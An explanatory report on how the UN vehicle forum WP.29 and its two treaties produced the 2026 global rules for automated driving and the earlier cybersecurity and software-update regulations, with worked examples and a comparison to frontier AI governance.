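# Why rival powers agree on safety rules for automated vehicles, and what carries over to AI

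## How countries make common rules for vehicles

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is the United Nations body in Geneva where governments write common technical rules for cars, lorries, motorcycles and their parts. Its rules cover headlamps, brakes, seat belts, tyres, exhaust fumes and, more recently, software. In June 2026 the forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

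The United States and China both helped lead the drafting of those rules, and neither blocked them, even though the US government was shutting Chinese vehicle software out of the American market on national security grounds at the time. How they still agreed on what makes a driverless car safe matters to anyone who hopes they will agree on safety rules for advanced AI. Part of the explanation lies in procedures much older than driverless cars, and in how much (or how little) a government promises when it agrees to a vehicle rule.

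### Who takes part, and how a text reaches a vote

WP.29 began in 1952 as a working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a regional commission whose 56 member states include the United States and Canada. WP.29 took on its present name and a worldwide role in 2000. Under UNECE's *Terms of Reference and Rules of Procedure* (1999), only governments and blocs such as the European Union can vote. UNECE members such as the United States can vote automatically, while countries outside the region, such as China, must first join at least one of WP.29's treaties. The EU may vote on behalf of its member states, with as many votes as they have.

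Carmakers' associations, standards bodies and campaign groups can speak and circulate papers at the forum, but they cannot vote. Governments have tended to let more of these organisations take part. In 2017 they allowed in organisations still waiting for formal UN status, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2017), an online archive of the forum's papers. In June 2026 they admitted SAE China, the Chinese society of automotive engineers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

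Six specialised working parties do the detailed work. WP.29 created GRVA, the working party for automated and connected vehicles, in June 2018 from its former group on brakes and running gear. Governments accredit GRVA's experts, most of whom are regulators or technical specialists from transport ministries and approval authorities. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that some come from organisations close to the car industry. The distinction between officials and observers is therefore less clear during drafting than it is in the voting rules.

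A new rule usually starts one level further down, in an informal working group, where experts can draft it without following formal UN procedure. Canada, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission, representing the EU, led the group on automated driving. Its secretariat came from outside government. GlobalAutoRegs lists its members as two carmakers' associations (the American AAPC and the international OICA), the Japanese standards centre JASIC, and the engineering standards body SAE International.

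A text goes from the informal group to GRVA, then to WP.29, and finally to the committee of the treaty it falls under. GRVA sent the draft global rules for automated driving to WP.29 in January 2026. In March the group's Japanese co-chair told WP.29 that some provisions were still in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark unsettled wording. The treaty committees voted in June. Only government representatives sit on those committees, according to UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), the forum's handbook. The people a rule will affect have usually argued over it for years before the committees vote.

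### Two treaties

WP.29 works through two main treaties. The older is the 1958 Agreement (current text in United Nations, 2016). The newer is the 1998 Agreement, formally the *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (UNECE, 1998). The UN publishes lists of the parties to the 1958 Agreement (United Nations) and the 1998 Agreement (United Nations, *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles*).

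| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What it produces | UN Regulations | Global Technical Regulations |
| Parties | 60, plus Cambodia since early 2026 | 40 |
| United States, China, Canada, India | Outside | Inside |
| EU, Japan, United Kingdom, Russia, South Korea | Inside | Inside |
| Vote needed | Four-fifths of parties present and voting | No objection from any party present and voting |
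| Effect on a party that does nothing | The rule enters into force for it | Its national law stays as it was |
| Foreign approvals | A party applying the rule must accept them | No duty to accept them |

The United States and China, then, belong only to the 1998 treaty. Russia, the EU and Japan belong to both.

The 1958 treaty's voting threshold used to be two-thirds and is now four-fifths. Australia, Malaysia, Russia and Japan proposed raising it because the EU could reach two-thirds alone, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*. In 2026, 35 of the 62 states then applying Regulation No. 177 were present for a vote on an amendment to it, and all 35 voted in favour. At that attendance, four-fifths is 28 votes, so the EU, with 27 votes, could have met the old threshold alone but needs at least one partner to meet the new one.

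The EU can block a new Regulation on its own. After the vote, parties have six months to object, and the Regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do. The EU's votes count by member state at this stage too, so its 27 objections out of about 60 would be enough. Otherwise, the Regulation enters into force for every party that has not opted out. A party can later stop applying it by giving a year's notice.

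Any party to the 1998 treaty, whether as large as the United States or China or as small as San Marino, can block a Global Technical Regulation by attending the vote and objecting. It must explain its objection in writing within 60 days, or the objection counts as a vote in favour. An abstention counts as not voting, so a government with doubts can let a regulation through without supporting it.

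A government that votes yes takes on a light duty. It must put the text through its own rule-making process and "seek to make a final decision expeditiously". It can decide against adopting the text, in which case it notifies the UN of its reasons. If it hasn't decided after a year, it files a status report, and another each year until it decides. WP.29 keeps these reports on a public website. The duty applies to a party "that votes in favour", so a government that abstains doesn't have to do any of this.

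The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, leads the American delegation at the State Department's request. In January 2026 it asked for public comments on the draft global rules for automated driving. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes the later steps in much the same loose terms as the treaty: each party would be expected to start a process to incorporate "parts or all" of the text, or explain in writing why it could not.

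### One headlamp in three countries

The two treaties coexist because countries check vehicles in different ways. Suppose, for example, that a manufacturer wants to sell a new headlamp in Germany, the United States and China.

In Germany, a headlamp needs type approval, meaning that an authority must approve the design before anyone can sell it. The manufacturer submits a lamp, and the authority or a designated test laboratory checks it against the UN Regulation on headlamps. The authority also checks that the factory can consistently make lamps identical to the one tested. If both the lamp and the factory pass, the lamp receives a mark with a capital E and the number 1, Germany's number under the 1958 treaty.

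Every other party applying the same Regulation must accept that mark and let the lamp onto its market "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". This mutual recognition is the main commercial benefit of the 1958 treaty, because one set of tests gives a manufacturer access to dozens of markets. If Japan, for example, later finds that the lamps on sale do not match the approved design, it tells the German authority, which must have the fault corrected. If the fault is technical, Japan may ban the lamps in the meantime, and Germany must normally withdraw its approval after three months if the fault persists.

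The E-mark has no legal force in the United States, which uses self-certification: the manufacturer declares, without prior government approval, that the lamp meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA issues these binding rules and can later test samples and force a recall. The standards set their own requirements for the beam, so a lamp that is legal in Germany may need a redesign before its maker can certify it for the United States.

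China, like Germany, requires official approval before sale, but it is not a party to the 1958 treaty. Chinese authorities must approve the car fitted with the lamp under Chinese national standards. Those standards borrow a good deal from the UN Regulations, so the lamp may well pass without changes. Its maker still has to go through the Chinese procedure, because no treaty obliges China to accept Germany's approval.

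Countries recognize an approval regardless of the manufacturer's nationality, though. A Chinese company can take its lamp to the German authority, earn the same E-mark and sell the lamp in every country that applies the Regulation, even though China never joined the treaty. Chinese firms therefore have a stake in UN Regulations on which China has no vote.

The example also shows why the United States would find the 1958 treaty awkward. A country that applies a Regulation must accept approvals from foreign authorities, even though the text mentions self-certification as an alternative way to apply one, and the American system has no official approval to offer in exchange. The 1998 treaty avoids this problem. Its rules set out what a vehicle must do and how to test it, and each country decides whether an official or the manufacturer certifies the result. The treaty's designers plainly wanted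 the United States to take part, since the quick route to bringing it into force required the European Community, Japan and the United States all to join. China joined in October 2000, less than two months after the treaty took effect.

### What counts as automated driving, and as frontier AI

A laboratory can measure a headlamp's beam, but the automated driving systems (ADS) covered by the June 2026 rules are harder to test. An ADS is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is active: steering, braking, watching the road and responding to what happens on it.

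Engineers usually classify driving automation on SAE International's scale from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the human drives, though the car may give warnings or step in briefly. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3 the system drives by itself in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its operational design domain, which is the specified set of roads, speeds and weather it is designed for. A robotaxi that serves one city is the usual example. A Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere a human could, but none is on sale.

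Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, which the June 2026 rules do not cover, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most to regulators because responsibility for watching the road passes there from the person to the system.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier this year may not next year. A driving system also runs on AI, often very advanced AI, but it only drives, and its maker can list the roads, speeds and weather it is meant for. A frontier model can be used for almost any task that a user can put into words or code, and nobody has an equivalent list for it.

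### What "agreement" can mean

Newspapers reported in June 2026 that countries had agreed on rules for driverless vehicles. Under these treaties that can describe quite different commitments.

The weakest commitment is support for a text. A government can vote yes in Geneva, or simply not object, without any change to its domestic law. Joining a treaty can commit a government to just as little. Cambodia acceded to the 1958 Agreement in February 2026 and declared in the same document that no Regulation would bind it. Viet Nam, Thailand and Australia made similar declarations when they joined, and Japan began in 1998 by accepting just five Regulations. Some of these countries have since applied more, but a country that starts with none may never apply any.

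A government goes further when it applies the common rule at home, writing it into its own law and holding manufacturers to it. The EU has repealed more than 50 of its own directives and replaced them with UN Regulations, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026). The 1998 treaty also allows a halfway position, called accepting, in which a country lets in products that comply with the global rule but does not adopt the rule itself.

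The most demanding commitment is to recognise a rival's approvals. A government that does so lets a foreign authority decide which vehicles are safe enough for its roads, and gives up the right to retest them first. Under the 1958 treaty, a party that applies a Regulation must accept approvals that other parties granted under its latest version, unless the product turns out not to conform. The party may also keep its own national rules.

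The United States has so far only supported the text of the rules on driverless vehicles. Sidley's lawyers, writing before the June vote, thought the United States would "almost certainly" not write the global rules into American law. China could apply them at home without taking on any obligation to American manufacturers, because the only vehicle treaty the two countries share does not require mutual recognition. For the same reason, the United States breaks no commitment under either agreement by excluding Chinese vehicle software.

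## The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles: how they were agreed and what they require

The June 2026 rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 Agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under the 1998 Agreement. The two are meant to have the same technical requirements. A manufacturer must run audited safety processes, test its automated driving system in several ways, argue in writing that the system is safe enough, and monitor it once it is on the road. Almost none of these requirements sets a numerical limit. This probably made the rules easier to agree on, but it is also the obvious criticism of them.

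### From the 2019 framework to the final draft

Estimates of how long the rules took depend on the starting point. Sidley puts the work at roughly ten years and NHTSA at five. Canada's delegate traced it back a decade, to an early WP.29 group on automated driving and to work on steering systems that act without the driver, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The later negotiation took shape in June 2019, when WP.29 adopted a framework document for automated vehicles. It set out safety principles and a table of current and future tasks linked to them. Japan presented the final changes on behalf of itself, China, the European Union and the United States, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles* (2019). South Korea and Sweden suggested further changes, but WP.29 adopted the four parties' version.

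The disagreements that month were about workload and sequence. Germany found the deadlines too ambitious and proposed looser ones. The European Commission wanted to work in phases, for example motorways first, then towns, then the roads between them. OICA, the international carmakers' association, preferred to take one use at a time, and complained that earlier work on automated lane keeping had put passenger cars ahead of lorries. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend the draft AV Framework Document* (2019) records no objection to the project itself.

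GRVA also agreed at that meeting that the leaders of the new working groups should come from Asia and the Pacific, Europe and North America. The groups covered functional requirements (what the system must be able to do), validation methods (how to show that it can), data recording, and cybersecurity and software updates. An American official was co-chairing the functional requirements group by January 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In March 2022, GRVA's chair presented papers from the groups on requirements and validation. Both papers were guidelines, which the chair said would suit the parties to either treaty, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

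The delegates spent about five years writing non-binding guidance before they turned it into regulation. The committee of the 1998 Agreement authorised a single informal group to draft both texts by mid-2026 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Informal Working Group on Automated Driving Systems*, 2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), a paper from July of that year, contains a first attempt to rewrite the monitoring guidelines as draft requirements. By then the members had argued through much of the substance at a stage when concessions had few consequences.

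GRVA approved both drafts in January 2026. The American delegate said the United States was proud of the work and considered it useful for industry and consumers. NHTSA then gave the public 30 days to comment on whether the requirements were technically feasible and brought safety benefits, whether they conflicted with existing American standards, how they might affect innovation, and what data supported or challenged them. Canada held its own consultation in the spring, in which it also asked whether Canadian driving conditions posed risks that the draft did not address, according to Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

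A workshop in Shanghai in February discussed the issues that were still open. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists them as data storage, audit procedures, the interaction between user and system, and how much documentation a safety case needs. None of these obviously set one bloc of countries against another.

GRVA's experts made the last edits in May. The drafting group had left out the agreed content of one of its working papers, and the experts restored it. They also discussed a proposal from the non-profit Sentient Futures to count animals among "other road users". Some experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects. An annex to the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviours, so the experts postponed the question to July (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments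 introduced in the draft*, 2026).

### The vote of 24 June

The committee of the 1998 Agreement established the Global Technical Regulation by consensus on 24 June 2026. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties in favour: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Press reports gave thirteen votes in favour, one more than the official list. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Any of the fifteen could have stopped the text by objecting. Russia's vote is perhaps as notable as China's, given its strained relations with most of the other governments on the list.

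The parties to the 1958 Agreement held a separate vote on the UN Regulation the same day. More than half of them took part, and CTV News reports that the vote was unanimous.

The speeches afterwards were mostly thanks, but they differed in how much they committed to. China's delegate said China was willing to implement the global rules and keep working on them. The American delegate praised the leadership of GRVA's chair and the American carmakers' association, AAPC, but the session report records no promise about American law. Canada's delegate was proud that the forum had kept to the "principle of neutrality", meaning that the technical requirements are the same under both treaties.

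Richard Damm, GRVA's chair, told reporters that getting all the large markets to agree had not weakened the rules: "This regulation is not a compromise on safety". Whether he is right depends on what one thinks a safety rule should contain.

### Two texts, and where each stands in law

The delegates needed two texts because no single treaty covers all the large markets. The drafters put the same requirements in both treaties, which avoided an argument about whose certification system is better.

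The two texts differ mainly in who reviews the manufacturer's safety case. Under the UN Regulation a type-approval authority does so, while under the Global Technical Regulation the role falls to a designated assessor, depending on the country (Inside Global Tech). Some of the late editing removed traces of one system from the other's text. In one paragraph of the global text, the drafters proposed replacing "approval authority" with "assessment" (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*). In November 2026 the working group was still correcting paragraph references in the Global Technical Regulation, such as 6.3.1.1 where the text should read 4.3.1.1, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The wrong numbers look like leftovers from the UN Regulation, whose matching chapters are numbered two higher.

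The UN Regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to the UN category codes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The two texts are at different legal stages. The Global Technical Regulation was completed on 24 June, when it entered the treaty's Global Registry, and national governments can now decide whether to adopt it.

The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The UN Secretary-General notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months from that date to object (United Nations, 2026). With about 60 parties, thirteen objections would block it. That many would be surprising after a unanimous vote, although governments that were absent in June can still object. If it is not blocked, the Regulation takes effect when the six months end, at the close of January 2027. GRVA's secretary also gave January 2027. UN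 News wrote in June that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which cannot be right for this text.

The package also amends older vehicle regulations, many of which assume a driver, a steering wheel and pedals. Expert groups prepared 92 amendments to 88 of these regulations, by GlobalAutoRegs' count. Without them, a vehicle with no steering wheel could satisfy the new Regulation and still fail the old ones.

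The other piece is a guidance document, meant to help manufacturers and authorities in different countries interpret the requirements the same way. Some governments wanted to finish it early, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that GRVA sent it to WP.29 for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. The UN Regulation could therefore be in force for about two months before governments agree on how to interpret it.

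### What a manufacturer has to show

A manufacturer starts by describing the operational design domain, including the lighting and the kinds of traffic that the system will meet. The rest of the file refers back to this description. For example, the manufacturer of a shuttle that runs by day on dry suburban roads doesn't need to provide evidence about snow, but the shuttle must then not operate in snow.

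Within that domain, the system must obey traffic law. Under the draft requirements quoted by Sidley, its driving "shall not cause a collision", and it must detect and respond to whatever matters for the driving task. If it cannot avoid a crash, it must aim to make it less severe. If something fails, or the vehicle is about to leave its domain, the system needs a safe fallback, such as handing over to a person who is ready to drive or stopping the vehicle. It must also guard against misuse that the maker could have foreseen.

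The general benchmark is that the system must at least match a "competent and careful human driver", which the text does not define in figures. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs treats this driver as a general concept, allows for national differences, and leaves the manufacturer to explain how it has applied the concept. A company might model how a good driver would react in a given situation and compare the system with the model, or write down how a good driver behaves and check the system against that description. The draft guidance does not presume that either approach is better, and a company may combine them.

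The rules also assume that the software does not learn while it drives, which Sandhu and colleagues describe as a ban on self-modifying AI. The manufacturer can still improve the system through software updates, but it needs controlled processes for them. A car must not change its own driving behaviour from one trip to the next, so it keeps running the software that an assessor examined.

The next requirement is a safety management system, which concerns the company more than the car. The manufacturer needs processes for managing safety during development, production and use, with periodic internal and external audits. The duties also extend to suppliers and software developers. Under the draft guidance, an authority would check, for example, that the company acknowledges the risks inherent in its work in its safety policy and explains there how staff are to take part in a culture of safety.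 It would also check that the company manages risks from third parties and looks for hazards in advance as well as reacting to incidents, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An auditor can verify that these processes exist and that people follow them, but the manufacturer needs tests to find out whether they make the car drive well.

Testing takes place in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and each method covers a weakness of the others. Simulation can run through huge numbers of situations cheaply, but its results are only as reliable as the model behind them, so manufacturers have to show that their simulation tools are credible and that they understand the tools' limits. Track tests use real vehicles but artificial conditions, while public roads are realistic but seldom produce the rare events that need testing. Authorities may audit the list of scenarios to see whether it covers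 what a company could reasonably foresee, and may demand demonstrations or more tests.

The safety case brings all this together in a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence meant to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. One claim might be that the vehicle yields to pedestrians who step out between parked cars at night. The argument would be that, at the speeds allowed in its domain, its sensors detect a person early enough for it to brake in time. The evidence might be simulated runs with varied clothing and lighting, a smaller number of track tests with dummies to confirm the simulation, and records from supervised driving in the city. An assessor can challenge any part of this, for example because the simulation never included rain or the road data came from streets with few parked cars.

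Once the vehicle is in service, the manufacturer must monitor it and report to the authorities. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, cybersecurity incidents, emergency manoeuvres and unauthorised modifications as reportable events. The manufacturer must report critical events promptly, in some cases with a follow-up within 30 days, and submit safety performance data every year. It must also be possible to switch the driving system off remotely and keep it off until someone authorises its return.

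The reporting list's entry on collisions caused an argument. One proposal was to delete "collision" as an example of failing to meet the driving requirements, because some collisions are another road user's fault and some are unavoidable, as when a person suddenly appears in front of the car (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*). The objection is fair, since the rule forbids the system to *cause* a collision, but it means that somebody has to decide what caused a crash before it counts against the system.

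Crashes are too rare for regulators to learn quickly from them alone, so regulators are also looking for earlier warning signs. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two measures, following distance and time to collision, on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, following distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Measures like these may eventually supply some of the figures that the rules lack.

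Finally, the vehicle needs a data storage system that records safety-relevant events and protects the records from tampering. Authorities must be able to retrieve the data through an electronic interface in standard formats, and the manufacturer must explain the data well enough for them to interpret it. After a crash, the records should show, among other things, whether the system or a person was driving. At GRVA's May 2026 meeting, China's expert named several items that needed further review, and the responsible group expects to revise its guidance by June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

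### A robotaxi in Germany and in the United States

Suppose a company has built a Level 4 robotaxi with no steering wheel. In spring 2027, it applies to carry passengers in one district of Munich and one of Phoenix, at up to 50 km/h.

For Munich, the company needs type approval. The EU already has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which also require a safety management system, an assessment of traffic scenarios and reports from vehicles in use, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Lawyers at Inside Global Tech expect the EU to add the UN Regulation to its system soon after adoption. According to the European Commission, UN Regulations can enter EU law either as a requirement or as an alternative to the EU's own rules, so the company may have a choice between the two for a time.

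Under the UN Regulation, the company would submit its safety management system for audit, along with a description of the operational design domain, the safety case and the test results that support it. The German authority, or a technical service it designates, reviews the file. Its experts might notice that the scenarios contain few trams, although Munich has many, and ask for more simulation and a demonstration on the road. If the answers satisfy them, the authority grants approval, and from then on the company sends it incident reports and yearly data.

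Other countries that apply the Regulation must then accept the German approval. In January 2026, Switzerland's delegate asked whether the draft's duties for approval authorities would also apply to authorities that only receive an approval from abroad. The British delegate replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. So Japan, for instance, would not review the safety case again. The company would presumably still have to extend the case before it could operate in Tokyo, because evidence about a district of Munich is of little use for a city where traffic keeps to the left.

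Germany may refuse the approval if the safety case is weak. It also keeps control over matters that vehicle approval does not settle, such as traffic law, liability, insurance and taxi licensing. An approved robotaxi could therefore still be unable to operate in Munich because it lacks an operating permit. GlobalAutoRegs records that OICA's representative called at the March 2026 session for more harmonisation in how countries allow automated vehicles to be used, which suggests that countries still decide much of this themselves.

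In Phoenix, the company files no safety case with the federal government, because no federal safety rule for automated driving systems is in force. As with the headlamp, the company certifies the vehicle itself, and the German approval has no legal effect. The company also follows any state rules. If the software is Chinese, the federal exclusion applies no matter how good the safety case is.

The company may still use much of the same file. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, with possible chapters on safety management systems, safety cases, testing and data reporting. The agency presented a summary to the UN working group, and GlobalAutoRegs has archived it. The topics overlap heavily with the UN text, so a company that had followed the UN rules for Munich would already have most of the material.

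The example becomes harder if one firm writes the driving software and another builds the car, which is common. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency consider approving the driving system as a separate unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. A supplier could then go through one audit and sell the system to several carmakers. But the paper warns that the requirements are hard to divide between the two firms, that one might withhold information from the other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

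### Whether the rules are too shallow to matter

A sceptic could say that governments, including Washington and Beijing, agreed so easily because they agreed on little more than a list of sensible topics. The text sets no maximum crash rate or required stopping distance. One of its few figures, a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared, was still in square brackets, marking it as provisional, in spring 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs). The law firm Sidley confirms that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements, and doubts that the United States will ever write it into law.

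In September 2026, three months after the vote, the United Kingdom, one of the six co-chairs of the group that wrote the rules, circulated a paper on inconsistencies in the UN Regulation. The UK had found requirements with no matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that matched no requirement. It also asked whether to align, simplify or remove the chapter on assessment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Some of these gaps may be matters of wording, but a requirement is weak if the Regulation doesn't say how to check it.

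Newer "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from seeing the road to deciding how to steer, add to the difficulty. Japan told the working group in October 2026 that such systems can be cheaper and more flexible, but that it is hard to see how they reach a decision or to reproduce their behaviour, and that accident investigators may struggle to find the cause of a failure (GlobalAutoRegs). A safety case depends on an argument for why a system is safe, which is harder to make if nobody can see how the system works. Japan proposed identifying the problems before considering amendments. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them the start of an evolving framework, and warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*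 (2026)).

The drafters reply that they never set out to write a list of pass/fail tests. When the group's Japanese co-chair presented the drafts in March 2026, he said they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The countries share a method for proving that vehicles are safe. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, praised the rules for not favouring any particular technology or use, and said they would help prevent the fragmented approaches that have made extra work for developers (University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026)).

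That choice makes technical sense because a driving system faces more situations than anyone can list. A company that knew the official test scenarios could tune its software to pass them and still have a car that drives badly in others. A single crash-rate limit would also apply the same standard to a slow campus shuttle and a motorway lorry. When a company has to argue that its system is safe in its own operational design domain, and an expert checks that argument for flaws, both can focus on the risks particular to that system.

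This answers the complaint about missing numbers fairly well, but it is less convincing on mutual recognition. When Japan accepts a German headlamp, it relies on a measurement that it could repeat in an afternoon. Accepting a German robotaxi means relying on German officials' judgement of a safety case, which is a long argument that two competent authorities could read and disagree about. Under the rules, authorities ask the same questions, but they may not accept the same answers. If one authority became known for being lenient, manufacturers would have a strong reason to apply there.

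Governments seem aware of this. In September 2026 GRVA set up a task force on sharing information about driving scenarios, and a workshop where authorities can compare how they apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Canada, France and Japan chair the workshop, while China and the United Kingdom act as go-betweens with the drafting group. The drafting group has a mandate for three more years and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, expects at least two rounds of amendments. Much of the depth that critics find lacking would have to come from this work and from the first real approvals.

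The text's flexibility let type-approval and self-certification countries accept one document, but it may also make that document harder to turn into a US standard. Federal law requires American safety standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley points out, and a rule that requires a company to argue that its risks are reasonable is neither. Sidley expects the document to have influence in other ways, by shaping what American regulators regard as credible evidence and by giving manufacturers a benchmark to use across markets. NHTSA's planned guidance fits that expectation, but guidance is voluntary, and the next administrator could withdraw it.

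The text will probably become a condition of sale for driverless vehicles in Europe and Japan, so the agreement is deeper there than in the United States, where the text is so far only a reference work. The agreement still has substance, because six governments with different legal systems now use the same words to describe what a company must prove before a car may drive itself.

### China's more detailed standard

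China plans to make the common text binding at home and to add to it. Two days after the vote, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said it was speeding up work on mandatory national standards for automated driving systems. These would build on the global regulation, adding more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and stronger requirements for training and informing users, to help prevent misuse (Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026)).

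China's delegate had told the other GRVA delegations about the plan in January, when the drafts were approved. The national regulation would follow the global draft but contain additional and more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese regulatory system. An official who must approve or refuse a vehicle before sale may well want firmer criteria than a safety case provides. The 1998 Agreement expressly allows national rules that are stricter than the global ones.

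The ministry also said that China had led the drafting of the regulation's core contents, shared its test data and submitted dozens of technical proposals. The claim to have led is probably slightly exaggerated, since six co-chairs shared the leadership. But the ministry has a reason not to depart far from the regulation, because it presents the text to the Chinese public as partly its own work.

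China would then have the strictest written rules of the three markets. The robotaxi company could start from its Munich safety case there, but it would also have to meet the extra Chinese requirements. If those requirements mostly add figures to what the global text already requires, other countries may adopt them in later amendments. If they require different tests or equipment, foreign manufacturers will again have to engineer a separate version for China.

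## The cybersecurity and software-update rules

In June 2020, six years before the vote on driverless vehicles, WP.29 adopted two rules with much the same structure, UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) on cybersecurity and UN Regulation No. 156 (R156) on software updates. They entered into force the following January. Both require an authority to examine how a manufacturer runs its business as well as what it builds.

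The task force that drafted the two Regulations had chairs from the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States, according to slides by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis. So the United States helped lead the drafting, even though it has never joined the treaty the Regulations fall under. Parties to the 1998 treaty got only non-binding recommendations on the same subjects.

### One certificate for the company, one approval for the car

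The cybersecurity rule, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), requires a manufacturer to first get a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning the processes it uses to find, rate and deal with security risks and test the result. The system must also cover suppliers and cars already on the road. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can recheck the company at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements.

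The manufacturer then needs a separate approval for each vehicle type. It must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the car, protect the car against the risks it finds, and test the protections. The authority reads the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated high. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored a listed threat, tested too little, or supplied too little information.

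If the company's certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the authority reviews the approvals of the cars that depend on it and may withdraw those too. *UN Regulation No. 156* requires a similar three-year certificate for software updates, but existing approvals remain valid when it expires. The difference makes some sense, because a car that stops receiving updates stays as the authority approved it, while a car that nobody monitors for new attacks becomes less secure.

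The manufacturer must report at least once a year on what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. These duties last until no cars of the type remain on the road, which may be decades after production ends. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA has received a request for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, and on which authority they concern.

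The drafters also expected authorities to judge the same evidence differently, a problem that robotaxi approvals now face. Before its first R155 approval, an authority must upload its assessment methods and minimum standards to DETA, a database that the approval authorities share. The others have 14 days to comment. If they still disagree, GRVA must agree on a common interpretation, which all of them must follow. Authorities also upload the approvals, so a sceptical country can study what another has accepted. GlobalAutoRegs reports that 23 authorities had uploaded 153,000 approvals of all kinds to DETA by November 2026.

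### Thirty threats and what to do about them

An annex to R155 lists 30 broad threats under seven headings, such as servers, communication channels, update procedures and human error. It gives examples of each threat, such as sending the car false satellite-positioning signals, tricking a mechanic into loading malicious software, or plugging an infected USB stick into the dashboard.

The annex matches the threats with 23 mitigations. Some are fairly specific. For example, a vehicle must verify that the messages it receives are authentic. Others give almost no detail: "Security controls shall be applied to systems that have remote access". The manufacturer must apply every listed mitigation that is relevant to its risks, and find another if the listed one is not enough. It must also consider threats that the annex omits.

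Attackers change their methods faster than governments amend Regulations, so a more detailed list would soon have been out of date. But the text offers little help to authorities deciding whether "security controls" are good enough, which is why sharing methods through DETA matters.

### How an inspector can tell which software a car runs

Type approval depends on the car on the road matching the one the authority approved. Wireless updates undermine this because they let a manufacturer change how the brakes or steering work after approval.

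R156 deals with this through software identification numbers called RXSWINs, where the X stands for the number of another UN Regulation. RX79SWIN, for example, identifies the software that matters for approval under Regulation No. 79, on steering (GlobalAutoRegs). For each number, the manufacturer keeps an auditable register of the software versions and of data for checking their integrity, such as hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

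An inspector can read the number, or the software versions behind it, through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the register. The steering number must change if new steering software requires a new or extended approval, but it stays the same when the car gets a new map display.

The task force is still deciding where these numbers should apply. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in April 2026 it chose an option to present to GRVA, with R155 and R156 still in square brackets.

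### A flaw in remote unlocking

Suppose a manufacturer offers a phone app that unlocks the car and releases its immobiliser. The app contacts the manufacturer's server, which sends a command to a communications unit in the car.

During development, the security team finds two relevant threats in the annex. An intruder could break into the server or manipulate the functions that operate the car remotely. The team rates both risks as high. It restricts access to the server and designs the car to obey only commands that carry the server's digital signature. Testers then send forged commands, and the car rejects them.

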